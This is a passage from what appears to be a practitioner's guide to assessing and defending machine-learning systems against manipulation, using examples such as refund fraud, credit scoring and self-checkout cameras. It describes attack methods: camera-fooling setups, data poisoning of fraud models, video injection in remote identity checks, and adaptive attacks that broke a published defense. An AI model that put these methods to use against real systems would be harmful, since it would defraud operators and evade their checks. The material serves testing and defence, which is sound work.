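Attackers are also constrained by cost. *CaFA* (2025) describes an attack that obeys a database's rules while limiting both how many fields change and how much each one changes. These limits reflect real effort better than a plain size limit does, but they don't measure the attacker's costs in money. Zeng and colleagues describe their own limit as a standardised stress test and recommend budgets based on the attacker's profit. For refunds, the tester could count the cost of the account, the goods and the time for each attempt, and stop when the attack would no longer be profitable.

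Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these tests. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked five types of neural network under realistic constraints. On a credit-scoring task, the networks' ordinary accuracy ranged from 66% to 70%, but their accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 54%. In predicting survival in intensive care, the network with the highest ordinary accuracy (79.8%) had the lowest accuracy under attack (5.3%).

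*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) describes an attack that first tries a fast gradient method, then runs a slower search only on the records where that method fails. This took as little as a fifth of the time of the search alone. An assessor with limited computing power can run tests in the same order.

### Physical tests for cameras

An attack that works on an image file may fail when somebody prints the image and holds it up to a camera. Vassilev and colleagues note that a physical attack has to survive changes in distance, angle and lighting, as well as the camera's limits. They cite researchers who misled face recognition with printed glasses frames, and others who made a model misread road signs by adding black and white stickers.

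A test of a self-checkout camera should use the shop's own camera, software and lighting, in a closed shop or a copy of the checkout. The assessor might combine five distances, three angles and two levels of light to get 30 conditions, and try to fool the camera ten times in each. Several people should take part, because one tester may always hold the object in the same way. Each tester should also repeat the attempts with an ordinary object of the same size, since a blank card that hides the barcode may work as well as an elaborate pattern.

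An attack should count as successful if the shopper leaves with an item they haven't paid for. A camera might misidentify a product in one frame and recognise it in the next, so counting misidentified frames would exaggerate the danger. Averaging over all conditions can understate it. If the attack always works in one condition and never in the other 29, its average success rate is about 3%, but a shopper who knows the right position will succeed every time. The assessor should also report the success rate in the attacker's best condition.

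For remote identity checks, the test also has to cover the connection between the camera and the software. The Shanghai tax fraudsters replaced the camera's pictures with a video, so testing only with masks in front of the lens would have missed their method.

### Controlled poisoning tests

Testers should add false records only to a copy of the training data, never to the data of a model in use. The operator can copy the training system and a fixed set of past data, keep the copy disconnected from live decisions and delete the resulting models afterwards. The tester then adds records that the chosen actor could plausibly supply. For the refund group, these would be false claims that the retailer's usual rule would label "honest". The tester shouldn't assign labels that the group couldn't obtain.

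The tester can repeat the training with false records making up, for instance, 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the data. All of them should pass through the operator's usual data checks, because a poisoning attack that a duplicate filter would remove is no threat. Three measurements matter:

- the model's errors on ordinary cases, which reveal general damage
- its errors on the kind of case the attacker cares about, such as false claims for expensive goods
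- for a backdoor, how often the trigger produces the desired output, and how often the same input does so without the trigger

The comparison needs several clean models as well as several poisoned ones. Training often involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data can make different predictions. If two clean models differ on 0.5% of claims, a 0.6% difference between a poisoned model and the clean ones is weak evidence that the poisoning had an effect.

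Testers should also be careful about what they conclude from a failed attack. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested one realistic way of choosing harmful examples for models that read a set of labelled examples each time they make a prediction. The method crowded the boundary between two classes with cases from the wrong side. It had no effect, and the researchers caution against applying that result to other ways of choosing examples.

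### What the testing tools do

Free software contains most of the standard attacks, so a tester rarely has to write one from the beginning. The tools do different jobs.

| Tool | Function | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Provides attacks, defences and measures for input manipulation, poisoning, extraction and privacy | Choose suitable attacks and measures |
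| Foolbox and CleverHans | Generate adversarial examples, mainly against neural networks | Add rules for tabular data and compare the results |
| Counterfit | Runs attacks from other libraries through a common set of commands | Connect the model and interpret the results |
| ML-Doctor | Tests mainly for privacy attacks | Test for input manipulation separately |
| TabularBench | Compares neural networks under field constraints on five fixed tasks | Write the constraints for any other data |
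| AURORA | Runs several attacks on a tabular model and writes a report | Check fixed fields and dependencies between fields |

Silva and colleagues say that most of the older tools generate attacks but offer no standard way to compare them. ART, for example, has advanced measures of robustness, but users must choose the right ones themselves. Shapira and colleagues object more broadly that ART and Foolbox test only the model and ignore the system around it and the abilities of particular attackers.

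Both criticisms are reasons to use these tools early, on the copy of the model. The tools won't show, for example, that refund staff approve claims too quickly on Monday mornings. To test the whole process, the retailer needs people who can buy goods, write plausible complaints and keep careful records.

### Testers who know the defence

A defence that stops known attacks can fail as soon as an attacker learns how it works. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of its details. Vassilev and colleagues observe that researchers have repeatedly published defences after weak tests, and that others have then broken them with stronger attacks.

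SABRE is a defense that processes an image before a model classifies it. Its developers presented it at a leading security conference in 2024 and reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on a standard set of small photographs from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the test code replaced part of the true gradient with a rough estimate, so the attack searched in poor directions. When he corrected one line, the success rate rose to 100%.

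The developers then revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each version with another tiny change. One revision rounded the pixel values, which left the attack with a gradient of zero. Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack, then restored it for the final measurement. The model's accuracy on the altered photographs fell to 0%. On images of handwritten digits, however, his attack on the second version succeeded only 21% of the time when the defence reduced every pixel to black or white.

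According to Carlini, the developers told him that SABRE was meant to resist only the attacks in their paper. An operator can't rely on that kind of protection, because an attacker is free to use others. He also points out that the published results contained warning signs, which an assessor can look for in any supplier's report:

- **Higher accuracy under attack.** On a speech task, the defended model was 84% accurate normally and 96% accurate under one of the attacks.
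- **A stronger attack that does worse.** An attack with 100 steps did less damage than one with a single step.
- **Accuracy where none is possible.** The report claimed about 93% accuracy at a size limit that lets an attacker turn any picture plain grey.
- **Several attacks of the same kind.** The developers tried no attack that works without gradients.

The last problem also affects credit models. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained models on manipulated loan applications and then attacked them, changing only fields that an applicant controls. Models trained on one gradient attack also resisted similar ones, but this resistance carried over much less to random corruption of the fields. Testing the models with the same attack used in training would have overstated their safety.

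Defences against privacy attacks also need testing against attackers who know about them. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines attacks that infer the data used to build a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a language model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one defence reduced the score of an attacker who was unaware of it to 0.548, but an attacker who knew about it reached 0.694.

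At the refund retailer, the tester should know that a rule compares each photograph with earlier ones, and roughly how close a match has to be. They can then test whether new photographs of the same broken cup get through. The group wouldn't know about the rule at first, so the retailer should also report the result of testing without this knowledge. The difference between the two results indicates how much the retailer would lose if the rule became known.

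### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true success rate could therefore still be about 1%. This figure can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, so the rate could still be about 10% after 30 failures, or about 0.1% after 3,000.

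This bound applies only to the kind of attempt the tester made. If the 300 attempts consisted of 15 tries with each of 20 methods, the bound for any one method would be about 18%. The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty slightly different crops of each of ten photographs make 300 files, but all the crops of one photograph may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the tester has only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

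An attack with a small success rate can still matter if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
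|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attackers may do better than the table suggests because they learn from each answer. They may also do worse, because repeating an attempt that always fails gains nothing and the retailer may close the account after refusing a claim.

Whether a 1% attack success rate is acceptable depends on the harm. If the refund group made 4,000 attempts a year on items worth $120, it would succeed about 40 times and cost the retailer $4,800. For a system that calculates insulin doses, one success in 100 attempts could kill somebody. The assessor should agree on a tolerable rate before the test and plan enough attempts to check whether the system meets it.

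When some attempts succeed, the assessor needs an interval around the measured success rate. If 12 of 20 claims succeed, the rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The group becomes the retailer's costliest threat at 42%, which is inside that interval, so the assessor can't yet tell whether the group ranks first. If 60 of 100 claims succeed, the interval is about 50% to 69%, all above 42%, and the group ranks first if the retailer's other estimates hold.

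### AI agents as auditors

Many hospitals have nobody who can program these tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) examined whether AI agents could carry them out instead. The agents were language models that could write and run their own code. Each received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions. It could use at most 40 commands to make four measurements, combine them into a score out of 100 and write a report.

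| Measurement | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| How well the model still ranks patients after a fast gradient sign attack prepared on a substitute | 35% |
| How well it resists membership inference | 25% |
| How closely its predicted probabilities match what happened to patients | 20% |
| How far a patient's data must move towards a case of the opposite class before the prediction changes | 20% |

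Three of the six tasks used data from 569 breast tumour samples, and the other three used about 70,000 intensive care records. For each dataset, the agents audited a logistic regression, a random forest and a tree-based model trained on manipulated examples. Every agent attempted each task three times, for a total of 54 runs. A run counted as correct if the final score was within 5 points of a reference answer and each measurement was within 0.10.

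| Agent | Correct runs | Average number of commands | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

The November 2024 version of GPT-4o ended five runs without submitting a report and submitted one empty file. In its remaining failure, all four measurements were acceptable, but it reported a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. The 95% interval for its success rate is 39% to 80%. Even 18 correct runs out of 18 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%, and that calculation treats repeated runs of the same six tasks as independent. Claude's three scores on each task were identical partly because it chose the same random seed as the reference solution.

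The instructions included the formula and an outline of each attack, so the agents had to implement an audit but not design one. They didn't test for poisoning or model extraction. None of the six models was a deep neural network, the usual kind for reading scans. The gradient attack could alter every feature. In the intensive-care data, these included age and sex, which no attacker could change by a fraction.

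Correct answers under attack may not be a good guide to security. Both models trained on manipulated examples scored perfectly against the gradient attack. Eniolade acknowledges that they may have resisted it, or that the substitute model used to create it may have been too different from them to produce a real attack. The weights behind the overall score come from his own companion paper, which had no independent peer review. Under those weights, a model that failed the gradient attack completely but did perfectly on everything else would score 65, enough for a verdict of "conditional" instead of "not recommended".

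The marking was also lenient for low scores. One model's correct score for resisting the gradient attack was 0.004, and an agent that reported 0.104 would have passed. No agent made that mistake, but the rule could hide an error about a model with almost no resistance.

Claude needed about 25 minutes for all six tasks, so an agent could save a hospital a lot of programming. Someone at the hospital would still have to choose the attacker, the fields that attacker can change and what counts as harm. They could check the agent's code by first running it on a model in which they had planted a weakness, since an audit that misses that weakness can't be trusted to find others.

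## Choosing between a more robust model and other safeguards

Suppose the refund retailer finds in tests that it pays 60 of every 100 disguised false claims. It can try to make the model more robust, or change the process around the model so that people gain less by misleading it. A robust model is built so that small or plausible changes to its input seldom make its output wrong. Such a model costs money to build and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary cases, while other safeguards often take up honest customers' time.

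### Adversarial training

The usual way to build a robust model is adversarial training, which repeats four steps:

1. The software takes a batch of training records.
2. It runs an attack, such as projected gradient descent, against the current model to find a harmful change to each record.
3. It keeps the true label on each altered record.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on the altered records, often mixed with unaltered ones.

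The software has to run the attack again for each batch because every adjustment changes which alterations do harm. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average error *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*). Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error within the size limit:

max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*), over all *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε

The protection is approximate, since the attack may miss the worst change, and it may not extend to changes larger than ε.

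At the gift-card shop, the developer could copy each known fraudulent order, replace the new account with an old one and keep the label "fraudulent". The algorithm would then give less weight to account age, so a thief would gain less by buying an old account. But it would also classify ordinary orders less accurately, because account age helps identify fraud in those orders. According to Raff and colleagues, robust models in general are less accurate because they forgo weak correlations that are useful in ordinary cases but that an attacker can exploit.

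The increase in computing depends mainly on the attack used in training. Each step of a gradient attack takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so a 40-step attack on every record multiplies the computing by roughly 41, while a single-step attack only doubles it. Raff and colleagues put the increase at 100 to more than 1,000 times, but their source is a 2018 paper, so the figure is a poor guide to the increase today. The size of the model matters at least as much to the total. At 100 times the computing, a fraud model that normally trains in five minutes would take a little over eight hours. A model that normally costs $100,000 to train would cost $10 million, and the operator would pay that again at each retraining.

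### How much accuracy a robust model loses

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has the most recent figures for images and compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the average loss relative to ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, then the results of the most robust model in each test.

| Test | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Most robust model, ordinary accuracy | Most robust model, accuracy under attack |
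|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes, limit on straight-line distance | 3.5 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes, limit on each pixel | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes, limit on each pixel | 17.5 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| Larger photographs, 1,000 classes, limit on each pixel | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracy from published sources, and about half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. The newest robust model dates from 2024. None of the tests used medical scans, so a hospital would have to measure its own loss of accuracy. Developers have some control over the size of that loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that on small photographs, increasing a setting that favours robustness lowered ordinary accuracy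 and raised accuracy under attack.

Results on tables vary much more. Simonetto and colleagues trained five types of neural network for credit scoring, with and without adversarial training.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5%, 73.9% | 7.9%, 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3%, 69.5% | 0%, 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0%, 65.5% | 2.4%, 10.4% |
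| STG | 66.4%, 15.6% | 53.6%, 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4%, 0% | 0.4%, 0% |

Adversarial training worked very well for two networks and ruined two others. A score of 0% on a yes-or-no question is odd, because even a model that gave every applicant the same answer would be right about some of them. The most likely explanation is that the score covers only one class of applicant. If so, the rise from 69.5% to 73.9% could also hide more mistakes about the other class.

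In loan data used by Niewzwaag and colleagues, adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method raised the accuracy of one neural network, a transformer, from 82.4% to 84.6% on honest applications. But the share of defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. The published results imply that a lender using the retrained model would have approved about 2,300 more good loans and 900 more bad ones in each test of 62,600 applications. That is a gain only if a bad loan costs less than about two and a half times the profit from a good one. The model's ability to rank applicants hardly changed, though, so the lender could probably catch most of the extra defaults by adjusting the approval threshold.

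The network trained this way ranked manipulated applications better (0.980, where 1 is perfect) than honest ones (0.901). Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifted the applicant's fields by a fixed amount, which the model learned to recognise. A real applicant who inflated their income by a different amount might escape notice. Training on a mixture of four attacks gave more balanced results. Under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a decision, the network with mixed training caught 75.6% of defaults, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary network. However, DeepFool was one of the four attacks used in the mixed training.

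Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training was the strongest defence they tested on fraud and credit data. They found input clipping, which pulls extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average, unreliable. Clipping has no effect on an attack that keeps every value within that range. They applied adversarial training only to neural networks, so a fraud department that uses decision trees would need to test an equivalent method.

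### Safeguards outside the model

Other safeguards make an attack more expensive, less informative or easier to reverse. Each suits particular attacks.

| Safeguard | Attack it mainly stops | How an attacker may get around it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder-to-fake inputs | Input manipulation using forms, pictures or bought accounts | Corrupt the source of the input | Extra steps, and exclusion of people without the right device or document |
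| A second check | Input manipulation that misleads only the model | Use a stolen identity that satisfies both checks | Delay and further questions |
| Limits on tries | Trial and error, and model extraction | Spread attempts over many accounts | Frequent users reach the limit |
| Less revealing outputs | Model extraction, membership inference and attacks that need scores | Make more queries | Less explanation of a refusal |
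| Signed data and labels | Poisoning of stored records | Supply false data before anyone signs it | Almost none, though staff have more work |
| Human review | Manipulation that a person can recognise | Overwhelm the reviewers or deceive them too | Delay, and strangers reading private information |

**Harder-to-fake inputs.** The refund retailer could ask customers to film the broken item in its app, next to a code that changes each time, instead of uploading pictures. An old picture would no longer work, although the app would have to detect modified phones like the one in the Shanghai tax fraud. Asking for the item back is a stronger safeguard, because a customer could no longer get the refund and also resell the item.

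Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a payment card or a cryptographic key before anyone can use the model, so that an attacker has to get past a barrier that is harder to beat than the model. They also recommend hand-written rules that attackers can't easily subvert. A second check should use different evidence from the model. If the two each miss 20% of false claims independently, only 4% get past both, but if they use the same photograph, a good forgery may get past both every time.

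If a retailer limits each account to ten claims, a group with 60 accounts still gets 600 tries, so the retailer should also count claims by address, device and bank account. Retraining the model often makes earlier tries less useful to the attacker, unless the attacker is also poisoning the training data.

**Less revealing outputs.** ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) giving users only the predicted class, without its probability. It warns that attackers often need very little information and can sometimes make up for what is withheld by sending more queries. This safeguard therefore works best alongside a limit on the number of queries.

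An operator can defend against membership inference with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the results. Raff and colleagues think this method can solve privacy attacks with only a small loss of accuracy, but ENISA warns that it can greatly reduce a model's performance. Raff and colleagues also say that it works best with plenty of data and few unusual records, so a hospital with 300 patients who have a rare disease has more reason to expect a large loss.

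**Signed data and labels.** A cryptographic signature that covers each record together with its label will fail to validate if anyone later changes either. Raff and colleagues note that an attacker would then have to corrupt the data before labelling or become a labeller. Signing both would fix the weakness in Mauri and Damiani's energy example, where the signature covered the sensor readings but not the labels. It would not help the refund retailer that labels every unchallenged claim "honest", because the false labels would have valid signatures. That retailer should leave unchecked claims unlabelled. ENISA adds that a larger training set can dilute poisoning meant to reduce a model's overall performance, but helps less against a backdoor.

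**Human review.** Reviewers add most when they can get evidence the model didn't have, for example by phoning the customer or examining the returned item. A reviewer who sees only the same convincing picture may make the same mistake, as radiologists did with altered lung scans.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards create friction for users but put no figure on it. An operator can at least calculate how much friction an attack justifies. Let *p* be the share of cases that are manipulated, *c*ₐ the cost of each successful attack and *d* the reduction in the attack success rate. A safeguard that costs each honest user *f* is worthwhile, before counting the operator's own expenses, if

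*f* < *c*ₐ*pd* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Suppose refunds average $120, 1% of claims are manipulated, and a safeguard lowers the manipulation success rate by 50 percentage points. The safeguard is then worthwhile only if *f*, its cost per honest claim, is below $0.61. Requiring a $6 return parcel for every claim would be far too expensive. If the parcel is required only for suspicious claims, of which perhaps one in ten is false, the limit rises to $6.67 and the parcel is worth its cost.

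### The break-even rule for a robust model

Raff and colleagues make a similar comparison for robust models. An ordinary model has accuracy *A*, and a robust one has accuracy *A* − *z*, where *z* is the loss. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its expected loss per decision is

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

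For the robust model they use its ordinary error rate for both kinds of case:

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

Setting the two equal and cancelling the shared terms gives

*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what its extra mistakes cost on ordinary cases. Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

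*z* = *c*ₐ*pA* ÷ [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*]

| Manipulated share *p* | Cost of a successful attack | Tolerable loss from 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same as an ordinary mistake | 0.95 points |
| 1% | Ten times an ordinary mistake | 8.7 points |
| 0.01% | Ten times an ordinary mistake | 0.095 points |

In the first case, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, and few image models would meet that standard. A model with 83% accuracy might lose 8.5 points when made more robust, which is about the average loss for the larger photographs in Bunzel's comparison. If all errors were equally harmful, the change would be worthwhile only if more than 10% of the model's inputs were manipulated. If successful attacks were ten times as harmful as other errors, the figure would be about 1.1%.

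The price of building the robust model raises the bar further. Spread over all decisions, let it be *D* per decision. When both kinds of error cost the same amount *c*, the robust model pays for itself only if

*c* > *D* ÷ (*pA* − *z*)

At $0.10 a decision, with *p* at 1% and a loss of 0.5 points, an error has to cost more than $0.10 ÷ 0.0045 = $22.22 to justify the robust model. If the loss is 0.95 points or more, no error cost is high enough to justify it. For a retailer with 1 million claims a year, $0.10 a decision is $100,000 a year. If a payment company spread the same $100,000 over 100 million decisions, it would pay $0.001 for each, and an error would have to cost more than $0.22. A large operator can justify a robust model that a small one can't, even if both face the same share of attacks.

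### Mistakes in the published equations

The paper's equations for this rule contain two errors that need correcting before use. Equation 2, the rearranged form, reads *pc*ₐ*z* + *c*ₙ = *p*(*c*ₐ*A* + *c*ₙ*z*), but the second term on the left should be *c*ₙ*z*. As printed, equal costs would give *pA* = 1, which is possible only if the model is perfect and every input is an attack. With the correction, equal costs give *z* = *pA*, the result stated in the text. Equation 3, which adds the price of robustness, has a minus sign before *c*ₐ*p* where the stated result requires a plus.

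The text also says that no attack on the robust model succeeds, but Equation 1 lets a share 1 − *A* + *z* through. Following the text would give *z* = *c*ₐ*p* ÷ [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)], which raises the tolerable loss from 0.95 to 1.01 points with equal costs, and from 8.7 to 10.1 points when attacks cost ten times as much. Both versions are too generous to the robust model. An operator that has run tests can use the measured fall in the attack success rate, *d*, instead:

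*z* = *c*ₐ*pd* ÷ [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)]

If adversarial training cut the attack success rate from 60% to 30%, the tolerable loss would be only 3.0 points, assuming *p* is 1% and the cost is tenfold.

Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model is most beneficial when the ordinary model is least accurate, and use this to argue against building one. Their equation implies the opposite, because for a given loss *z*, the saving *c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) grows as *A* rises.

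### Whether most companies should do without

Raff and colleagues conclude from this rule that most companies shouldn't build robust models. This conclusion depends heavily on *p*, which few companies know. They rate black-box and gray-box input manipulation as realistic threats, but use their own judgement to estimate *p*, and only as "low" or "medium". The next table gives the value of *p* above which a robust model is the better choice, assuming that an ordinary model has 95% accuracy and ignoring the cost of training.

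| Loss of accuracy | Attacks cost the same as mistakes | Attacks cost 10 times as much | Attacks cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.53% | 0.053% | 0.0053% |
| 1 point | 1.05% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 5 points | 5.3% | 0.55% | 0.056% |

Fraud rates in the three payment datasets that Zeng and colleagues used, one of them simulated, range from 0.17% to 3.5%. If every fraud were a manipulation that the robust model could stop, losing one percentage point of accuracy would be worthwhile across that range when attacks cost ten times as much as mistakes. If they cost the same, it would be worthwhile only near the top of the range. Many thieves don't disguise their purchases, so the true *p* may be much lower. The recommendation against robust models is therefore sound for a company with good evidence that *p* is low, but a company that has never estimated *p* can't rely on it.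 Auditing a random sample of decisions can set an upper limit on *p*.

The rule also uses a single *p* for both models, which assumes that attackers don't react to the choice of model. Suppose manipulated cases make up 0.1% of the total and cost ten times as much as mistakes. The tolerable loss is 0.94 points, so a robust model that loses two points isn't worth using. If word spreads that the ordinary model is easy to fool and the share of manipulated cases reaches 1%, the tolerable loss rises to 8.7 points and the robust model becomes worth using. Attackers can also adapt to the robust model by making larger changes, or kinds of changes that its training didn't include. The operator should therefore measure *d* with testers who know about the defence.

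AI tools could raise *p* in the same way by making each attempt cheaper. The size of this effect depends on what an attempt costs besides labour. In the earlier example, each refund claim costs the organised group $12 on the resale and $2 for the account. Software can write the complaint and draw the crack in the cup, but it doesn't reduce that $14. Sending altered files to a malware filter has no such minimum cost, so automation could multiply the attempts. Safeguards that require goods, money or a person's presence should therefore remain more effective than those that depend on forgery being difficult.

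The strongest argument for trying other safeguards first is that they reduce *p* itself. If they lower it from 1% to 0.1% in the tenfold case, the loss of accuracy worth accepting falls from 8.7 points to 0.94, and most of the reason for a robust model disappears. Some operators can't use this approach. In their case review, Raff and colleagues found robust methods most useful where intruders had already stolen data, or where customers could take the product apart at home, as with Cylance's antivirus software. Limits on tries and less revealing outputs don't help against an attacker with a private copy. Raff and colleagues also advise companies that supply models to other businesses to consider robustness early. A hospital that buys a finished scan reader usually can't retrain it, so it has to ask the supplier how the model performs under attack and how much the protection reduced its accuracy.

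## Monitoring a deployed system for manipulation

Whether a robust model is worth using depends heavily on *p*, the share of cases that people manipulate, and *p* can change after an operator has chosen its safeguards. An operator therefore monitors a deployed system to catch particular attacks and to keep its estimate of *p* up to date. Automatic alerts help mainly with catching attacks, while estimating *p* takes careful checks of randomly chosen cases.

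### How Nubank decides what to watch

Almeida explains on the engineering blog of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, that a model is open to manipulation when users control some of its features and have a reason to mislead it. He advises teams to find out how much each feature affects the model's score, whether users can change the feature, and which of its values raise or lower the score.

He gives the example of a health insurer that offers benefits to people at high risk of heart disease and lets customers report their own age. A partial dependence plot, which plots the average prediction at each value of one feature, shows that the predicted risk climbs steeply from about age 54. The insurer should therefore watch for a rise in customers who say they are just over 54. It can worry less about people who falsely claim to be 30, since they only reduce their own chance of a benefit.

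The same reasoning gives the refund retailer a short list. The effects in this table are invented.

| Feature | Effect on the estimated chance of fraud | Who can change it | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery company's record | Large: falls if the driver reported damage | Almost nobody | Unusually many damage reports from one driver |
| Account age | Large: falls sharply after two years | Anyone who buys an old account | Old accounts that make a claim soon after a new password or address |
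| Stated reason | Moderate: lowest for "arrived damaged" | Every customer | The share of claims that give this reason, for each product |
| Value of the item | Moderate: rises above $150 | Anyone who chooses what to buy | Claims for slightly less than $150 |

Averages can hide an attack on a few cases, so Almeida recommends also charting the extremes of each feature, such as the 1st, 10th, 90th and 99th percentiles. He also recommends separate charts for different groups of users. In one of his examples, the reported age jumps among people who use a web browser, but the overall average hardly moves because most customers use mobile phones. Raw inputs need their own charts too. The gift-card shop's model uses only whether an order exceeds $200, so a sudden surge of $199 orders would be obvious in a chart of the raw amounts but wouldn't show up in a chart of the feature.

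Almeida would base alerts on business decisions, because alerts on every score and feature produce so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. For card purchases, his example rule raises an alarm if the refusal rate over the last six hours is more than 20% below the rate for the same hours a week earlier. Comparing with the previous week allows for regular weekly patterns.

At the refund retailer, the rule would detect only large attacks. If claims arrived evenly, the retailer would receive about 685 every six hours and hold 137 of them for staff. About 170 extra paid claims in six hours would lower the share of claims held by a fifth, from 20% to 16%. That could happen if somebody posted a successful trick online, but the organised group makes only about 11 claims a day. Chance alone would set off the alarm in about 2% of checks, or once every 12 days with four checks a day.

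### Patterns that suggest manipulation

Comparing cases with one another can reveal other signs of manipulation. People who try different inputs usually stop once they get what they want, so their cases tend to cluster just past the threshold. Suppose that in a normal month 2,000 refund claims have an estimated chance of fraud between 18% and 20%, just low enough for automatic payment, and 1,900 fall between 20% and 22%. If those counts change to 2,500 and 1,400, customers may have learned which wording gets a claim paid. A trick that moves cases far past the threshold leaves no such cluster. For example, an old account took the $150 gift-card order far below the shop's threshold.

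Groups that spread their claims over many accounts often reuse a device, bank account, delivery address or photograph. Families and student residences also share addresses, so a link between accounts justifies a closer look but doesn't prove fraud. Raff and colleagues suggest comparing what customers do with what the operator knows about them. In their example, a user of a translation service who appears to live in France but sends queries in many language pairs, none of which includes French, may be copying the model.

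An employee overrides the model by going against its decision, for example by paying a claim it held. If one employee approves 30% of held claims and colleagues approve 15%, that employee may be helping accomplices or may be receiving easier cases. Assigning held claims at random rules out easier cases as the explanation. If the whole department's approval rate rises, staff may have too many claims to examine properly.

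Outcomes that arrive late make recent months look safer than they are. If 60% of payment disputes arrive within 30 days of the purchase, and 30 have arrived in that time for last month's orders, there will probably be about 50 eventually. The operator should group disputes by the date of purchase and compare each month with earlier months when they were the same age.

### Why drift alarms miss small attacks

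Many operators already use software that detects drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the truth. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), divides a feature into ranges and compares the current share of cases in each range, *a*, with the share in older reference data, *e*:

PSI = sum over all ranges of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

The reference data is usually divided into ten ranges of 10% each, with an alarm at a PSI of 0.2. Suppose the organised group's 4,000 claims a year all fall into one range and the other 996,000 are spread as before. The PSI is then about 0.00014, less than a thousandth of the alarm level. The group would have to file nearly 19% of all claims to set off the alarm.

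Dividing the data into segments makes the group easier to see. If all 4,000 claims were for headphones, and honest customers made another 10,000, the PSI for that product would be about 0.4. But the retailer would receive only 38 headphone claims a day, few enough to make false alarms likely. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset in which nothing had changed. PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day. The retailer would have to check headphones weekly to collect enough claims.

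The other detectors in Singh's experiment raised few false alarms at 200 records a day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a feature with the reference, detected an artificial shift in people's ages on up to 90% of days, while maximum mean discrepancy missed almost every shift. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, meant to allow for testing many features at once, reduced false alarms but made detection worse. His detailed results don't support the claimed reduction, because they list the same number of false alarms with and without the stricter threshold.

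A drift alarm can correctly detect a change that no attacker caused. Every January, for example, a retailer receives more claims for unwanted or broken gifts, which changes the mix of products and prices although nobody is cheating. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether a model's predicted probabilities match what happens. The paper notes that the monitor can also raise an alarm when the model improves. The monitor may react late or not at all to a brief disturbance. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detection methods miss some patterns of drift, which attackers may exploit.

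### Outcomes the operator never sees

A payment company learns of fraud it missed when cardholders dispute the charges, but it doesn't learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate, because the payment never took place. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which describes a fraud detector that revises its own rules, points out that each new blocking rule also hides the outcomes that could show the rule was wrong.

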